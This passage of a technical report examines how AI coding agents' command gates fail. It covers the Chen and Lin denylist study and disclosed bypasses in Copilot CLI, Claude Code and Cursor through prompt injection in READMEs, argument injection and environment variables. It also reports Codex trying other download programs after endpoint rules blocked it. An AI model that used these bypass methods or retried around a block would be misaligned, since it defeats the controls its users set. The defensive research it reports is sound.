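Blocking the rest of the list would cause trouble for developers. It includes `dotnet` and `msbuild`, which build software for Microsoft's .NET platform, and `bash` and `wsl`, which run Linux tools on Windows. A coding agent may need any of them. A company could exempt its developers' machines from those entries and still block mshta, but each exemption leaves a program that an attacker can use to run code.

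Application control may already block mshta. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, mshta will not run any code if a policy covering ordinary user programs is active. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of government security standards, requires Microsoft's block list at the upper two of its three levels, according to Microsoft's guidance on the standards. Administrators should test the list after installing it. In July 2025, the security firm Varonis reported that a wrong version number in a list Microsoft had suggested for AppLocker, an older control product, left a gap.

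Companies without full application control can use a smaller set of restrictions in Microsoft Defender. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes 19 rules, none of which names certutil or mshta. Several still apply to what attackers do with them:

- One stops JavaScript or VBScript, the usual languages of HTML Applications, from launching a downloaded program. Microsoft acknowledges that some business software legitimately does this.
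- Another blocks scripts that look deliberately scrambled, and now covers PowerShell too.
- A third blocks copies and imitations of Windows system tools, which helps against renamed programs.
- A broader rule blocks any program file that is too new or too rare, unless it is on a trusted list. Software that a developer has just compiled could easily fall into this group.

Administrators can run most of these rules in audit mode, which records what a rule would have blocked. In warn mode, the user can dismiss the warning and lift the block for 24 hours.

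The simplest measure is to remove or disable the program. This is often realistic for mshta, which depends on versions of Internet Explorer that Microsoft no longer supports. *Monitor or Block Microsoft HTML Application (MSHTA) Utility* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organizations to look for custom applications that need mshta before they block it.

If such an application exists, CISA suggests a firewall rule that blocks mshta's network access. The application can still run from the computer's disk, but mshta can't fetch a script from an attacker's server. Microsoft added the same measure to its security recommendations in spring 2026. It isn't automatic, and Microsoft advises administrators to check for dependent scripts and business applications first. If a local HTML Application starts another program, the rule doesn't apply to that program, because it makes its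 own connections.

Certutil is harder to restrict because administrators need it, and cutting off its network access would interfere with certificate checks. PowerShell is even harder to restrict. MITRE's *Execution Prevention* recommends PowerShell's Constrained Language mode, which keeps the shell available but restricts features that can call Windows functions directly. Some development scripts need those features, so a team should try the mode on a few machines first.

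### When a coding agent starts the process

The security company Sophos examined a week of data from its Windows endpoint product in June 2026 to see which detection rules AI coding agents had set off. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, 2026) describes one case in which OpenAI's Codex, trying to install Python, attempted to download the installer with certutil. Sophos' software blocked it, and one second later Codex tried again with a different location for the file. It tried several more variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to bitsadmin, which a different rule blocked.

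The installer was genuine and came from python.org. The certutil commands would have triggered Roth and colleagues' rule too, because they contained both a download option and a web address. Sophos found no sign that anyone had told Codex to use either program.

Trying another method after a rule blocks the first used to be a useful clue that an intruder was human, because a simple malicious script fails when it is blocked. Sophos notes that harmless agents now routinely try other methods too.

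Codex's commands must already have passed its own command gate, because Sophos' software acts on processes as Windows starts them. A rule may have allowed the commands, the user may have approved them, or someone may have turned approvals off. Sophos doesn't report which. Its endpoint data doesn't include commands that a gate refused, so it can't show how well agents' gates handle Windows LOLBins.

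Downloads were also a minor part of what Sophos saw. Measured by the number of machines affected, credential access accounted for 56.2 percent of the blocks and execution for 28.8 percent. Much of the credential access came from a tool in GStack, a popular collection of agent skills. The tool uses PowerShell to decrypt browser data so that the agent can control a browser, and password stealers decrypt the same data. In another case, Claude Code listed the credentials stored in Windows while running with an option that skips its permission prompts, which left the endpoint rules among the few remaining checks.

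Sophos published percentages but not the number of machines or commands behind them, so readers can't calculate how often an agent sets off an alarm in a normal day's work. Sophos calls the analysis a first pass and describes the shift as "not large yet". The analysis is good evidence that agents cause these alerts, but it gives a company little basis for estimating how many to expect.

The parent process helps much less in these cases. Elastic, another security company, investigated an alert on a Mac where shells running under Claude Code had opened a network tunnel and installed a program that starts automatically. Claude Code is a signed product that developers use all day, so the parent looked trustworthy while the processes beneath it resembled an attack. The agent often starts a shell, which then starts the other processes, so an investigator has to look further back than the immediate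 parent to find the agent.

Exempting every process that a known agent starts would suppress the alert when a prompt injection has worked, because an agent that has followed a malicious README has the same name, signature and parent processes as one that is installing Python for its user.

Sophos recommends a more selective approach, in which vendors adjust some rules to recognize known agents and leave others unchanged. It adjusted a PowerShell rule, more than five years old, that had begun to match the way agents format commands. Rules against decrypting browser passwords or trying one LOLBin after another should stay as they are, because those actions are risky whoever performs them. Sophos also tells customers to decide what agents may do on their machines. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* advertises a product that lets administrators restrict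 shell commands, file access and skills across several coding agents. Both companies sell endpoint security, so their advice favors more of it, but the case for narrow exceptions doesn't depend on buying either product.

For the Python installer, a narrow exception might require a known agent, the official address and a valid signature from the Python Software Foundation. Installing Python in advance would be easier. A company can also tell its agents which installation method to use. When Sophos' software blocked certutil, Codex tried another download program. The KTH hook returns a message explaining what to do instead, which gives the agent less reason to keep trying other programs.

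## Lists of forbidden commands: a test of 1,709 denylists

When Sophos' software blocked certutil, Codex tried bitsadmin instead. A denylist in an agent's command gate has a similar weakness, because blocking one program leaves the others available. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, withdrew its denylist after outside researchers showed how little it could stop.

Cursor's auto-run mode let the agent execute commands without asking. Users could list commands they considered unsafe, and Cursor promised to ask for permission before running them. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) reported four ways to get around the list, all of which disguised, nested or packaged a command so that the filter no longer recognized it.

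Cursor first replied that users should have written better denylists. A user who had also listed the shells, for example, would have been harder to attack. Cursor then told Backslash Security that it would retire the denylist in release 1.3. That release switched auto-run to allowlists, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. Cursor now promises less for allowlists too. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records a June 2026 change to the documentation, which describes allowlists and the model that judges other commands as "best-effort guardrails".

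Cursor's first reply is worth testing, because most of the four methods relied on the filter misreading a command's text, which a vendor can fix. A careful denylist might still work if the filter matched every rule perfectly. In June 2026, Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists under that assumption and found gaps in most of them.

### Six rules for one secrets file

Developers often keep passwords and API keys in a file called `.env`. One open-source project on GitHub used these rules to stop Claude Code from printing such files:

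```
"deny": [
  "cat *.env*",
  "head *.env*",
  "tail *.env*",
  "less *.env*",
  "more *.env*",
  "grep *.env*"
]
```

The asterisk stands for any text. The first five programs display all or part of a file, and `grep` prints the lines that contain a search term. The list leaves out programs that can also display a file's contents but that people mainly use for other jobs, such as copying or comparing files. This is documented behavior, not a security flaw. Claude Code treats its usual file-comparison command as read-only and normally runs it without asking.

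Chen and Lin define this kind of gap formally. A deny rule *r* takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* (the words after the program's name), and the gate refuses the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) returns true. A denylist *L* refuses a command if any of its rules does. The result depends only on how the command is written.

An operation, by contrast, is a change in the system's state. If *S* is the set of possible states, an operation *o* is a function from *S* to *S* that maps the state *s* before the command to the state *o*(*s*) after it. Printing a file counts as a change because the contents end up in the command's output. Two commands perform the same operation if they have the same effect, even if they work differently internally.

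A denylist incompletely blocks an operation *o* if both of these lines are true:

```
some command performs o, and L refuses it
some command performs o, and L does not refuse it
```

If only the first line is true, the list fully blocks the operation. If only the second is true, the study ignores the operation, on the assumption that the list's author never meant to block it. For example, the six rules above don't block reading the project's README, but that isn't a gap in the list.

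### How ShellSieve finds the gaps

Finding out what a denylist misses requires knowing what every program on the computer can do. Manuals describe this in prose with no common format, so Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to read them.

For each program, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) receives the help text, the manual page and any entry in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of Unix programs that attackers can misuse. It then proposes arguments that might make the program perform one of seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. The instructions rule out pipes and chains of commands, so the program must perform the operation alone.

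Language models sometimes invent command options, so ShellSieve runs each proposed command in a sandbox and checks what happened. To test whether a command can read a file, it puts a random marker in a new file, runs the command and searches the output for the marker. To test whether a command can change permissions, it starts with known permissions and uses the command to request different ones, so a command that does nothing fails the test. ShellSieve ignores warnings and error codes because a command can produce them and still print a secret.

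When a proposal fails, ShellSieve sends the error message back to the model, which can correct the command or give up. It allows up to five rounds of repair, so the model can fix commands that were nearly right, such as one with a mistyped option.

ShellSieve puts the programs named in each denylist through the same process, but keeps only the commands that the list would block. These commands show which operations the list blocks in at least one form. ShellSieve then searches the machine for other programs that can perform those operations without matching a rule, and counts each one as a bypass.

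The experiment took three hours on a standard Debian Linux installation and cost $25 in model fees. An attacker who has read a project's rules on GitHub could easily afford a similar search.

### What the lists missed

The denylists came from settings files in public GitHub repositories. Chen and Lin found 24,453 repositories with denylists for Claude Code and took a random sample of 1,000. They added 573 lists for OpenCode, an open-source agent, and 136 for Codex, where the feature was still experimental. Together the lists contained 13,332 rules, or about eight each.

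For each operation, the researchers counted how many of the lists that blocked at least one form of it failed to block another. The share ranged from 69.0 to 98.6 percent. Each percentage excludes lists with no rule affecting that operation, so it is not a share of all 1,709 lists.

Which agent a list was written for made little difference. For every operation, more than 46.2 percent of the lists for each agent had a gap. The researchers also grouped projects by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and found rates above 44.4 percent in every group. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations. Their developers may have been more careful, but there were only 11 such projects, so a single list could shift the rate by nine percentage points or more.

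A command that gets past the denylist may not run, because the gate may still refer it to a person for approval. Chen and Lin nevertheless treat the denylist as the main protection because people approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97 percent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't show how often people would approve a command that prints their passwords.

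The percentages have a more serious problem. ShellSieve has no direct evidence of what a denylist's author wanted to block, so it infers this from what the rules do block. Python can read, write and delete files, so the study would treat a rule against Python as an attempt to prevent all three. A rule against `curl` could count as an attempt to stop files being created, because `curl` can save what it downloads, even if the author only cared about network access.

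Chen and Lin reply that authors keep their lists short to avoid obstructing ordinary work, so the blocked operations are a reasonable guide to what the authors wanted to block. This is convincing for the six `.env` rules, which all do the same thing, but less convincing for a rule that bans a general-purpose program. The published rates may therefore exaggerate how often authors failed to do what they intended.

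The bypasses ShellSieve found are real, because each one worked in the sandbox. It probably missed others, since the model can fail to identify some of what a program can do.

### Why authors leave commands out

One possible explanation is that people who write denylists don't know the missing programs exist. Chen and Lin ranked programs by popularity, using a survey of which software Debian users install, and found that less popular programs were more likely to be bypasses. The trend was especially steep for reading, writing and creating files, but popularity made almost no difference for deleting them.

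This is weaker evidence of ignorance among list authors than it appears, because a program counted as a bypass if it got past even one list. With about eight rules per list, almost any program that could perform the operation would get past at least one list. The trend may have more to do with what the rarer programs can do than with what list authors know.

Denylist authors may also deliberately leave out programs with several uses, because blocking them would interfere with normal work. The 35 programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but small by the usual convention for the measure the researchers used. In a random pair with one program from each group, the more versatile program gets past more lists about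 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

But a program that can do more things has more chances to get past a list, whether or not the author thought about it. So the result is consistent with authors making a deliberate choice, but doesn't show that they did.

Chen and Lin also considered whether denylist authors overlook programs that are normally used for something else. They used the TLDR pages, a set of short community-written guides to the most common uses of each command. Among programs whose guide mentioned the operation, 40.1 percent were bypasses, compared with 5.7 percent of the others. That is the opposite of the pattern expected if hidden abilities were the main problem. Chen and Lin conclude that most of the missing commands are openly documented.

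That conclusion is a little too strong. Programs that can't perform an operation mostly have guides that don't mention it, which lowers the percentage of bypasses in that group. The group may also be much larger, so it could contain more bypasses in total despite the lower rate. For reading, 15.3 percent of the programs whose guide didn't mention it were still bypasses. Interviewing the people who wrote the denylists would be a better way to find out why they left these commands out.

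### The cost of a complete list

Whatever the reason for the gaps, the obvious repair is to add the missing commands. Chen and Lin counted how many a list would need in order to block each operation fully on their Debian machine:

| Operation | Fewest extra commands | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
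| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

A list needed 180 more commands on average, and 603 at worst, to close every gap in what it already blocked. The average is lower than the figure for reading alone because many lists don't block reading.

Few people would write 217 extra rules to protect one file. An agent could hardly work under those rules, because they would block many of the programs it needs to search, compare and edit code. The next software a developer installs might also add another program that can read files.

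Blocking permission changes would do little against download-and-run, though it seems to have far fewer drawbacks. It could stop an agent from marking a downloaded script as executable, but a shell can read and run a script that lacks execute permission.

The count assumes that people add programs one at a time, but some agents allow broader rules. In Claude Code, a wildcard can stand in for the program's name, so one rule could block every command that contains `.env`. That would block many of the plain forms, but also harmless commands, such as one that tells Git to leave `.env` out of the repository. It would still miss commands in which the shell fills in the file name after the check.

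A denylist can be complete when the check that enforces it controls every route to what it blocks. According to Anthropic, if a user denies the entire Bash tool, Claude Code removes it from the model's set of tools, so rewording a Bash command makes no difference. But the agent then can't use Bash to run tests.

### A gap in Claude Code's own list

Chen and Lin also tested a built-in list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second language model reviews commands in place of the user. A command that matches a user's allow rule normally skips this review. That would be dangerous if the rule covered a program that can run any code, so auto mode uses the list to find and ignore such rules.

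In June 2026, 43 percent of active command-line users had an allow rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing any shell command.

Claude Code's source code is private, so the researchers worked out the list by experiment. They identified 19 entries: ten language interpreters, six commands that run code through package managers, and three local or remote shells. The list lacked a standard text-processing program that comes with every Unix-like system. It has its own small programming language and can start Bash, so a rule that allows this program in effect allows Bash too. The researchers reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they wrote the paper.

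The gap is narrower than the word "bypass" suggests. If a program is missing from the built-in list, its command skips the judge only when one of the user's allow rules covers it. Otherwise the judge reviews the command as usual, and the list itself doesn't refuse commands. The 43 percent figure doesn't show how many people the gap affects, because it refers to rules for interpreters that the list was designed to catch.

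In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic had already described the list as a best effort based on real-world use and warned that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A later version also sets aside allow rules for Claude Code's Monitor tool, which runs its commands through a shell, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### From file operations to downloads

Chen and Lin left network access out of the seven operations because testing it would have required fake servers and more complicated checks. They also left out code execution because running a program has no single effect on files that ShellSieve could look for. Their percentages therefore don't measure how many denylists would fail to stop download-and-run.

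Denylists probably have similar gaps for download-and-run commands, though. To stop these commands, a denylist would have to cover every way of fetching code or every way of executing it. Windows alone has certutil, mshta, bitsadmin and PowerShell for fetching. The list in Claude Code's auto mode was meant to name the programs that can run arbitrary code, but it missed one that is on every Linux machine, even though a well-resourced developer wrote it. That is only one case, and the number of missing download commands could be much smaller than the 217 for reading files, because many more programs need to read files than contact the internet.

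Rules that allow a download program but try to restrict its addresses are also unreliable. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub. The rule can fail to match a legitimate GitHub download if an option comes before the address or a variable holds it. An address that looks acceptable can also redirect the download to another site.

For better control, Anthropic recommends denying `curl`, `wget` and similar programs, and letting the agent use its built-in web-fetching tool, limited to a list of permitted domains. It advises adding the sandbox's network limits when the restriction must not be bypassed.

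### The case for short denylists

Many people write denylists to prevent accidents rather than to stop an attacker. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, calls deny patterns "guardrails against accidents". The instructor's settings contain about 20 such patterns, including rules against overwriting shared Git history and formatting a disk. All other shell commands run without a prompt. The instructor relies on other habits for safety, such as keeping copies of important work elsewhere and reviewing changes, and warns students not to start with such loose settings.

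Anthropic's internal log of such accidents includes a case in which an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. A one-line rule against the usual command for deleting remote branches might have prevented that, without needing a second model to judge the command.

Deny rules are also more dependable than instructions to the agent. In Claude Code they apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off permission prompts. An instruction such as "don't push" can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a "hard guarantee". But a deny rule blocks only commands that match it, and a rule against `git push`, for example, doesn't match if the agent puts an option between the two words.

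Chen and Lin's data support the claim that a denylist can't contain an agent that is following an attacker's instructions, because an attacker who can choose the command needs only one gap. The data don't show that denylists are useless against accidents, because ShellSieve searches for any command that would work, however unlikely an agent is to write it. A list could miss 200 ways of reading a file and still catch the one that the agent normally uses. To measure how well denylists prevent accidents, researchers would need to replay commands from real sessions and count how many harmful ones each list stopped.

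Even without an attacker, an agent may write a command in a form the denylist doesn't block. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user said they had added `npm` to the denylist because the agent kept starting a server at inconvenient moments. The agent still started it, using a command that set a variable before calling `npm`. Claude Code's deny rules now match commands with that kind of prefix.

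If a short denylist is meant only to prevent accidents, an occasional miss may be acceptable, especially if the user can restore the damaged files from a backup. But a backup doesn't help once an agent has printed a password where an attacker can read it. To protect secrets in a file like `.env`, the operating system needs to restrict access to the file no matter which program tries to open it, or the developer can keep the secrets off the agent's machine.

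## Lists of commands assumed safe: GitHub Copilot CLI and three audited agents

A denylist fails when its author leaves out a dangerous command. An allowlist should fail more safely, because the gate escalates any command that isn't on it. But an attacker can exploit an entry that can do more than its author assumed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such entries in several popular agents, including some that the vendors had built in.

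### Why some commands run unasked

An agent working on unfamiliar code lists folders, searches files and looks through the project's history many times before it edits anything. According to Trail of Bits, developers let agents use standard programs such as `find`, `grep` and `git` because they are fast and well tested, and leave the vendor with less code to maintain. If the agent had to ask before each command, the user would face a stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless, so vendors approve in advance the commands they consider read-only, meaning commands that inspect the system without changing it.

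The simplest gate of this kind checks only the program's name. In Python, it could look like this:

```
SAFE = {"ls", "cat", "grep", "find", "git"}
run_unasked = words[0] in SAFE
```

Here `words` is the command split into a list, and `words[0]` is its first item, the name of the program. The other words don't affect the result.

In Chen and Lin's notation, where a command *c* comes with arguments *a*, this gate looks only at *c*. It is safe only if *c* is harmless with every possible *a*, and many common programs don't meet that condition. Take `sort`, which puts lines of text in order:

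```
sort names.txt
sort -o sorted.txt names.txt
```

The first line prints the sorted names on the screen. The second writes them to a file, overwriting it if it already exists. Whether `sort` is read-only depends on the whole command.

### The download Copilot CLI didn't ask about

GitHub (2026) made Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, generally available on February 25, after a preview that began in September 2025. The same day, the security firm PromptArmor told GitHub that the agent could download and run a program without asking for approval. The firm's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes the attack.

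Copilot CLI runs a shell command without asking the user if they approved that command in advance, if they turned on a mode that approves everything, or if the command is on a built-in list of commands treated as read-only. GitHub warns that in the approve-everything mode, Copilot can run any command the user can. PromptArmor's attack needed only the built-in list.

In the demonstration, a user had copied an open-source project to their machine and asked Copilot for help with it. An instruction planted in the README led the model to propose a command that began with a standard utility from the read-only list. People often use this utility to print their environment variables, which changes nothing, but it can also start another program with some of those variables changed. The gate recognized the utility and treated the words after it as ordinary arguments, although they included the name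 of a download tool. The attack also used the utility to start a shell that ran the downloaded script.

Copilot CLI has a separate check that asks the user before the agent contacts a web address. For shell commands, it looks for programs on a list of network tools, such as `curl` and `wget`, and uses text patterns to extract the addresses. This check never ran because the gate hadn't recognized the download tool as a program. PromptArmor had already confirmed that a plain `curl` request triggered an approval prompt. Both protections relied on the same faulty reading of the command, so they were less independent than they looked.

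GitHub confirmed the finding and closed the report a day later, calling it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and adding that it might make the feature stricter in future. In its reply, GitHub didn't explain why it considered the risk small. Copilot does show a warning when someone starts it in a new folder, but the warning says Copilot may run commands "with your permission", which most users would take to mean that it asks first.

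Soon afterwards, in version 1.0.3, released on March 9, GitHub stopped treating the utility as safe to run without approval. Three days earlier, it had fixed a separate flaw in how Copilot CLI assessed shell expansion, which is recorded in *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitHub has also expanded the read-only list. Version 1.0.3 added `sed` text-editing commands classified as safe, and a May release added read-only commands from GitHub's own command-line program. By November, according to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes*, Copilot CLI also had a sandbox and a review feature called Assisted Permissions, so users no longer have to depend on the list alone.

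PromptArmor demonstrated one working attack and gave no success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that the gate would approve the command, especially since GitHub confirmed it, but it doesn't show how often Copilot's models would follow the instructions in such a README. The published method worked only on macOS. The firm says it found others, some specific to Windows, and withheld the details because GitHub hadn't fixed them. Users could start Copilot with an option that denied the utility by name, but PromptArmor warned that this wouldn't cover every command with a similar gap.

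### Three agents and their approved programs

The Copilot attack used a program whose normal functions include starting other programs. In October 2025, Trail of Bits had already shown that programs with much narrower functions can create the same risk through their options. It described attacks on three popular agents but didn't name them because the vendors were still dealing with its reports. The auditors required each attack to work with a single prompt.

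One agent had a long list of approved commands, including the one that runs tests for the Go programming language. That command has an option to run the tests through another program. The auditors told the agent that their team always tested this way and supplied a shell command that would download and run a script. The gate checked only the test command, so it didn't block the shell or the download tool, though neither was on the approved list.

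Another agent was much stricter. It approved few commands, filtered out well-known options for starting other programs, and asked before creating a file. The auditors found two approved programs whose options the agent didn't restrict. One could save text of their choosing to a file, and they used it to create a script. The other, a search tool, could pass each file through a helper program before searching it, and they used this option to run the script. The agent had refused an earlier attempt to create a file with the first program, but the auditors got past this by combining two of the program's options and encoding the text.

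In the remaining case, the model supplied only the text to search for, and the harness put it into a command for a file-finding program. The auditors had the agent create a small script with its file-writing tool and then search for text that began with a hyphen. The harness had checked which program to start but not how that program would read its input, so the file finder treated the text as an option and ran the script.

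In the last two tests, the auditors' scripts only opened the Mac's calculator. The auditors typed the prompts themselves. They say the same prompts work when an attacker places them in code comments, repositories or logs, but don't report how often. In the stricter agent, writing the request as JSON, a common data format, almost always got the model to run the command, which suggests that the model itself offered little resistance.

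### Argument injection and the GTFOBins catalogue

All three attacks use argument injection, in which an attacker inserts text into an approved program's arguments to change what the program does. In command injection, the attacker adds a second command, for example after a semicolon. A gate that looks for extra commands won't detect argument injection, because the line contains only one command.

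The weakness comes from the way programs receive their arguments. On Linux and macOS, a new program gets a list of words. By convention, a word that begins with a hyphen is an option, but the list doesn't record whether a developer, a user or a stranger's README supplied it. The confusion also happens by accident. Suppose someone wants to find the text `-v` in a file of notes:

```
grep "-v" notes.txt
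```

This doesn't work because `grep` treats `-v` as its option for showing lines that *don't* match, takes `notes.txt` as the text to search for, and waits for keyboard input. The quotation marks make no difference because the shell removes them before `grep` starts.

An option passed by accident usually produces a confusing result, but one passed deliberately can be dangerous because many Unix programs have options that start other programs. A program that produces long output, for example, may let the user choose another program to display it. GTFOBins, the public catalogue that Chen and Lin's tool consulted, lists such features and describes how someone who isn't supposed to have a shell can use them to start one, or to read or write files. LOLBAS does the same for Windows. Most of these features are documented and intended, so security updates won't remove them.

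Trail of Bits tells vendors to compare their lists of safe commands with these catalogues regularly, and security testers to do the same when they look for a way past a gate. An entry in GTFOBins is a good reason to take a program off the list or control its options. A program without an entry may still be unsafe, because the catalogue contains only what people have discovered and submitted.

### Claude Code's filters for dangerous options

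A vendor can also keep a program on the list but block its dangerous options. In 2025, Claude Code approved several commands by default, including `echo`, `sort` and `sed`, and used a text pattern for each one to block unsafe arguments. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) explains how these filters failed. RyotaK, an engineer at the security firm GMO Flatt Security, began investigating after Claude Code ran a command without asking for permission, even though its permission prompts were on.

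The design put a denylist of options inside an allowlist of programs, and the denylist had the usual gaps:

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The filter left out a dangerous option | 3 |
| The program accepted a shortened form of a blocked option | 1 |
| The program's own instruction language could run commands | 1 |
| The filter divided the line into arguments differently from the program or shell | 2 |
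| The filter missed code hidden in a shell expansion | 1 |

For `sort`, the pattern blocked the option for writing to a file but missed a less familiar one that starts another program. A longer list of blocked options would have fixed that, but it wouldn't have helped with `sed`, whose editing instructions can run a shell command without any dangerous option. In another case, the filter treated every option as taking a value. After an option that took none, it read the name of the program about to run as the value and approved the command.

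The shell expansion failure affected even `echo`, because Bash ran the attacker's code while preparing the arguments, before it ran `echo`.

Anthropic published its advisory on December 3, 2025, under the number CVE-2025-66032 (CVE is a public numbering system for security flaws). GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reproduces the text, which is much shorter than RyotaK's account and mentions only errors in parsing short options and the shell variable that defines where words end. According to the advisory, a reliable attack requires untrusted content in Claude Code's context. This condition is easy to meet when the agent is working on a stranger's project. Users with automatic updates already had the fix, which arrived in version 1.0.93.

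According to RyotaK, Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist. An allowlist gate specifies which arguments are acceptable, an idea that later researchers developed into positive specifications for each program. The change is an improvement because an option the vendor has overlooked now leads to a question for the user instead of silent approval.

The gate still has to split the command into arguments correctly, and Anthropic has published several more advisories about that. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a parsing error that let `sed` write to any file. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) covers writing files with `sed` through a pipe, and OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) covers a parsing error involving `find`. GitHub took on the same problem when Copilot CLI began to distinguish safe `sed` commands from unsafe ones.

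### Cursor and the environment of an approved command

A gate could check every argument correctly and still misjudge a command, because programs also take instructions from their environment variables. A harmless pair of commands shows the effect:

```
export TZ=UTC
date
```

`export` is a shell built-in, a command that the shell runs without starting a separate program. Here it sets the time zone for later programs in the same session. The text of the `date` command is unchanged, but it now prints the time in UTC.

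In Cursor versions before 2.3, some shell built-ins ran without approval in auto-run mode, even when the allowlist was on and didn't include them. An attacker could use prompt injection to set, change or remove environment variables that influence trusted commands, according to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-22708, has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

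Pillar Security, the firm that found the flaw, describes it in *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026). The built-ins ran even when the allowlist was empty. Some developer tools read a variable to decide which program should display their output, so changing that variable can make a routine command such as `git branch`, which lists a project's branches, start the attacker's program. If the user had put `git` on the allowlist, no prompt appeared. Otherwise, the prompt showed a genuine and apparently harmless command that even a careful user would have approved. Lisichkin also found built-ins that could write files or run code immediately through features of the shell's syntax.

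Attacks through environment variables are older than coding agents. Lisichkin drew on research that the security firm Elttam published in 2020. At that time, an attacker normally needed access to the machine to set the variables, and with that access probably had easier ways to run code. An agent that follows injected instructions can set the variables for the attacker. When the advisory came out, CISA recorded no known exploitation.

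Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" the following month and released the fix in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval when its parser can't classify a command. This blocks attacks that use unrecognized built-ins, but variables can still change what an approved program does. GitHub addressed part of the same problem in June. According to the release notes *github/copilot-cli v1.0.60*, Copilot CLI asks before it runs commands that set variables controlling Git's configuration or the loading of shared code. Lisichkin's demonstration used Python and Perl variables, which the release notes don't list.

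Lisichkin argues that vendors should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Later in the same article, Lisichkin recommends carefully curated allowlists but warns that they are still risky. The later advice is easier to defend, because an isolated agent can still damage the project it is working on.

### Building commands more safely

For agents that must run commands without a sandbox, Trail of Bits recommends several ways to reduce the risk from approved programs.

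An agent can call a program without a shell. In Python:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "TODO", "notes.txt"], shell=False)
```

Python starts `grep` directly and passes it the other two words unchanged. If one of them contained a semicolon, a pipe or a variable, `grep` would receive it as plain text. This would have stopped the attack on Claude Code's `echo`, because no shell would have expanded the arguments. It would also have disabled the pipe in the Copilot attack, though the approved utility could still have started another program.

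The audits show that argument injection works without a shell. Trail of Bits writes that most agent systems already ran approved commands without one, but the eight agents that Li studied a year later all used a shell. One likely reason is that models often write commands with pipes and wildcards, which need a shell to work.

To keep text from turning into an option, the harness can put a separator in front of it:

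```
grep -- "-v" notes.txt
```

The two hyphens mean that no more options follow, so `grep` now finds the lines that contain `-v`. Putting this separator before the model's search text would have stopped the attack on the file finder. It doesn't protect against a model that can also write the part of the command before the separator. It also doesn't help when the program treats its ordinary input as instructions, as `sed` does. Some programs don't recognize the separator, including `echo`, which prints it.

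A stronger design gives the model a separate tool for each job. The developer writes a function, called a handler, that checks the model's input and builds the command:

```
def find_text(text):
    if not text or len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("Use 1 to 200 characters")
    return subprocess.run(
        ["grep", "-r", "-F", "--", text, "src"],
        shell=False, capture_output=True)
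```

The model can choose only the search text. The developer has fixed the program, the options and the folder, `src`. `-r` makes `grep` search the whole folder, and `-F` makes it treat every character of the search text literally. The harness can also start `grep` with a fixed set of environment variables, so variables the agent changed earlier have no effect. Trail of Bits considers handlers significantly better than a list of safe commands, partly because each handler gives the developer a single place to inspect the input.

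Handlers take work to write and maintain, and a badly built one fails, as the file-search attack showed. They protect little if the agent also has an ordinary shell tool with a broad allowlist, because an attacker can inject instructions to use that tool instead. Correct handlers can also be dangerous together if one can create a script and another can run it. Trail of Bits recommends logging every command and involving the user again when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious, but doesn't define "suspicious".

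Trail of Bits advises vendors that don't use handlers to shorten the list drastically. In August 2025, Anthropic blamed an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" for a flaw that let Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user, according to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025). A shorter list leaves the vendor fewer program options to understand and check, but the user has to answer more approval requests, and people approve almost all of them. The `echo` case shows that a short list isn't enough when a shell processes the arguments.

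Teams can apply the same advice to the rules they add themselves. An entry for `git status`, which reports changed files, is much narrower than one for every `git` command. But the safety of even that entry depends on the project folder, because Git reads settings from it. In May 2026, GitHub added protection to Copilot CLI against malicious Git repositories hidden inside a project, which could lead to remote code execution.

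## Parsing a command before judging it: Continue and the Copilot CLI repair

A filter that matches patterns against the raw text of a command can misjudge it, because the shell rewrites the text before running it. Two harmless lines show the mismatch:

```
date
"date"
```

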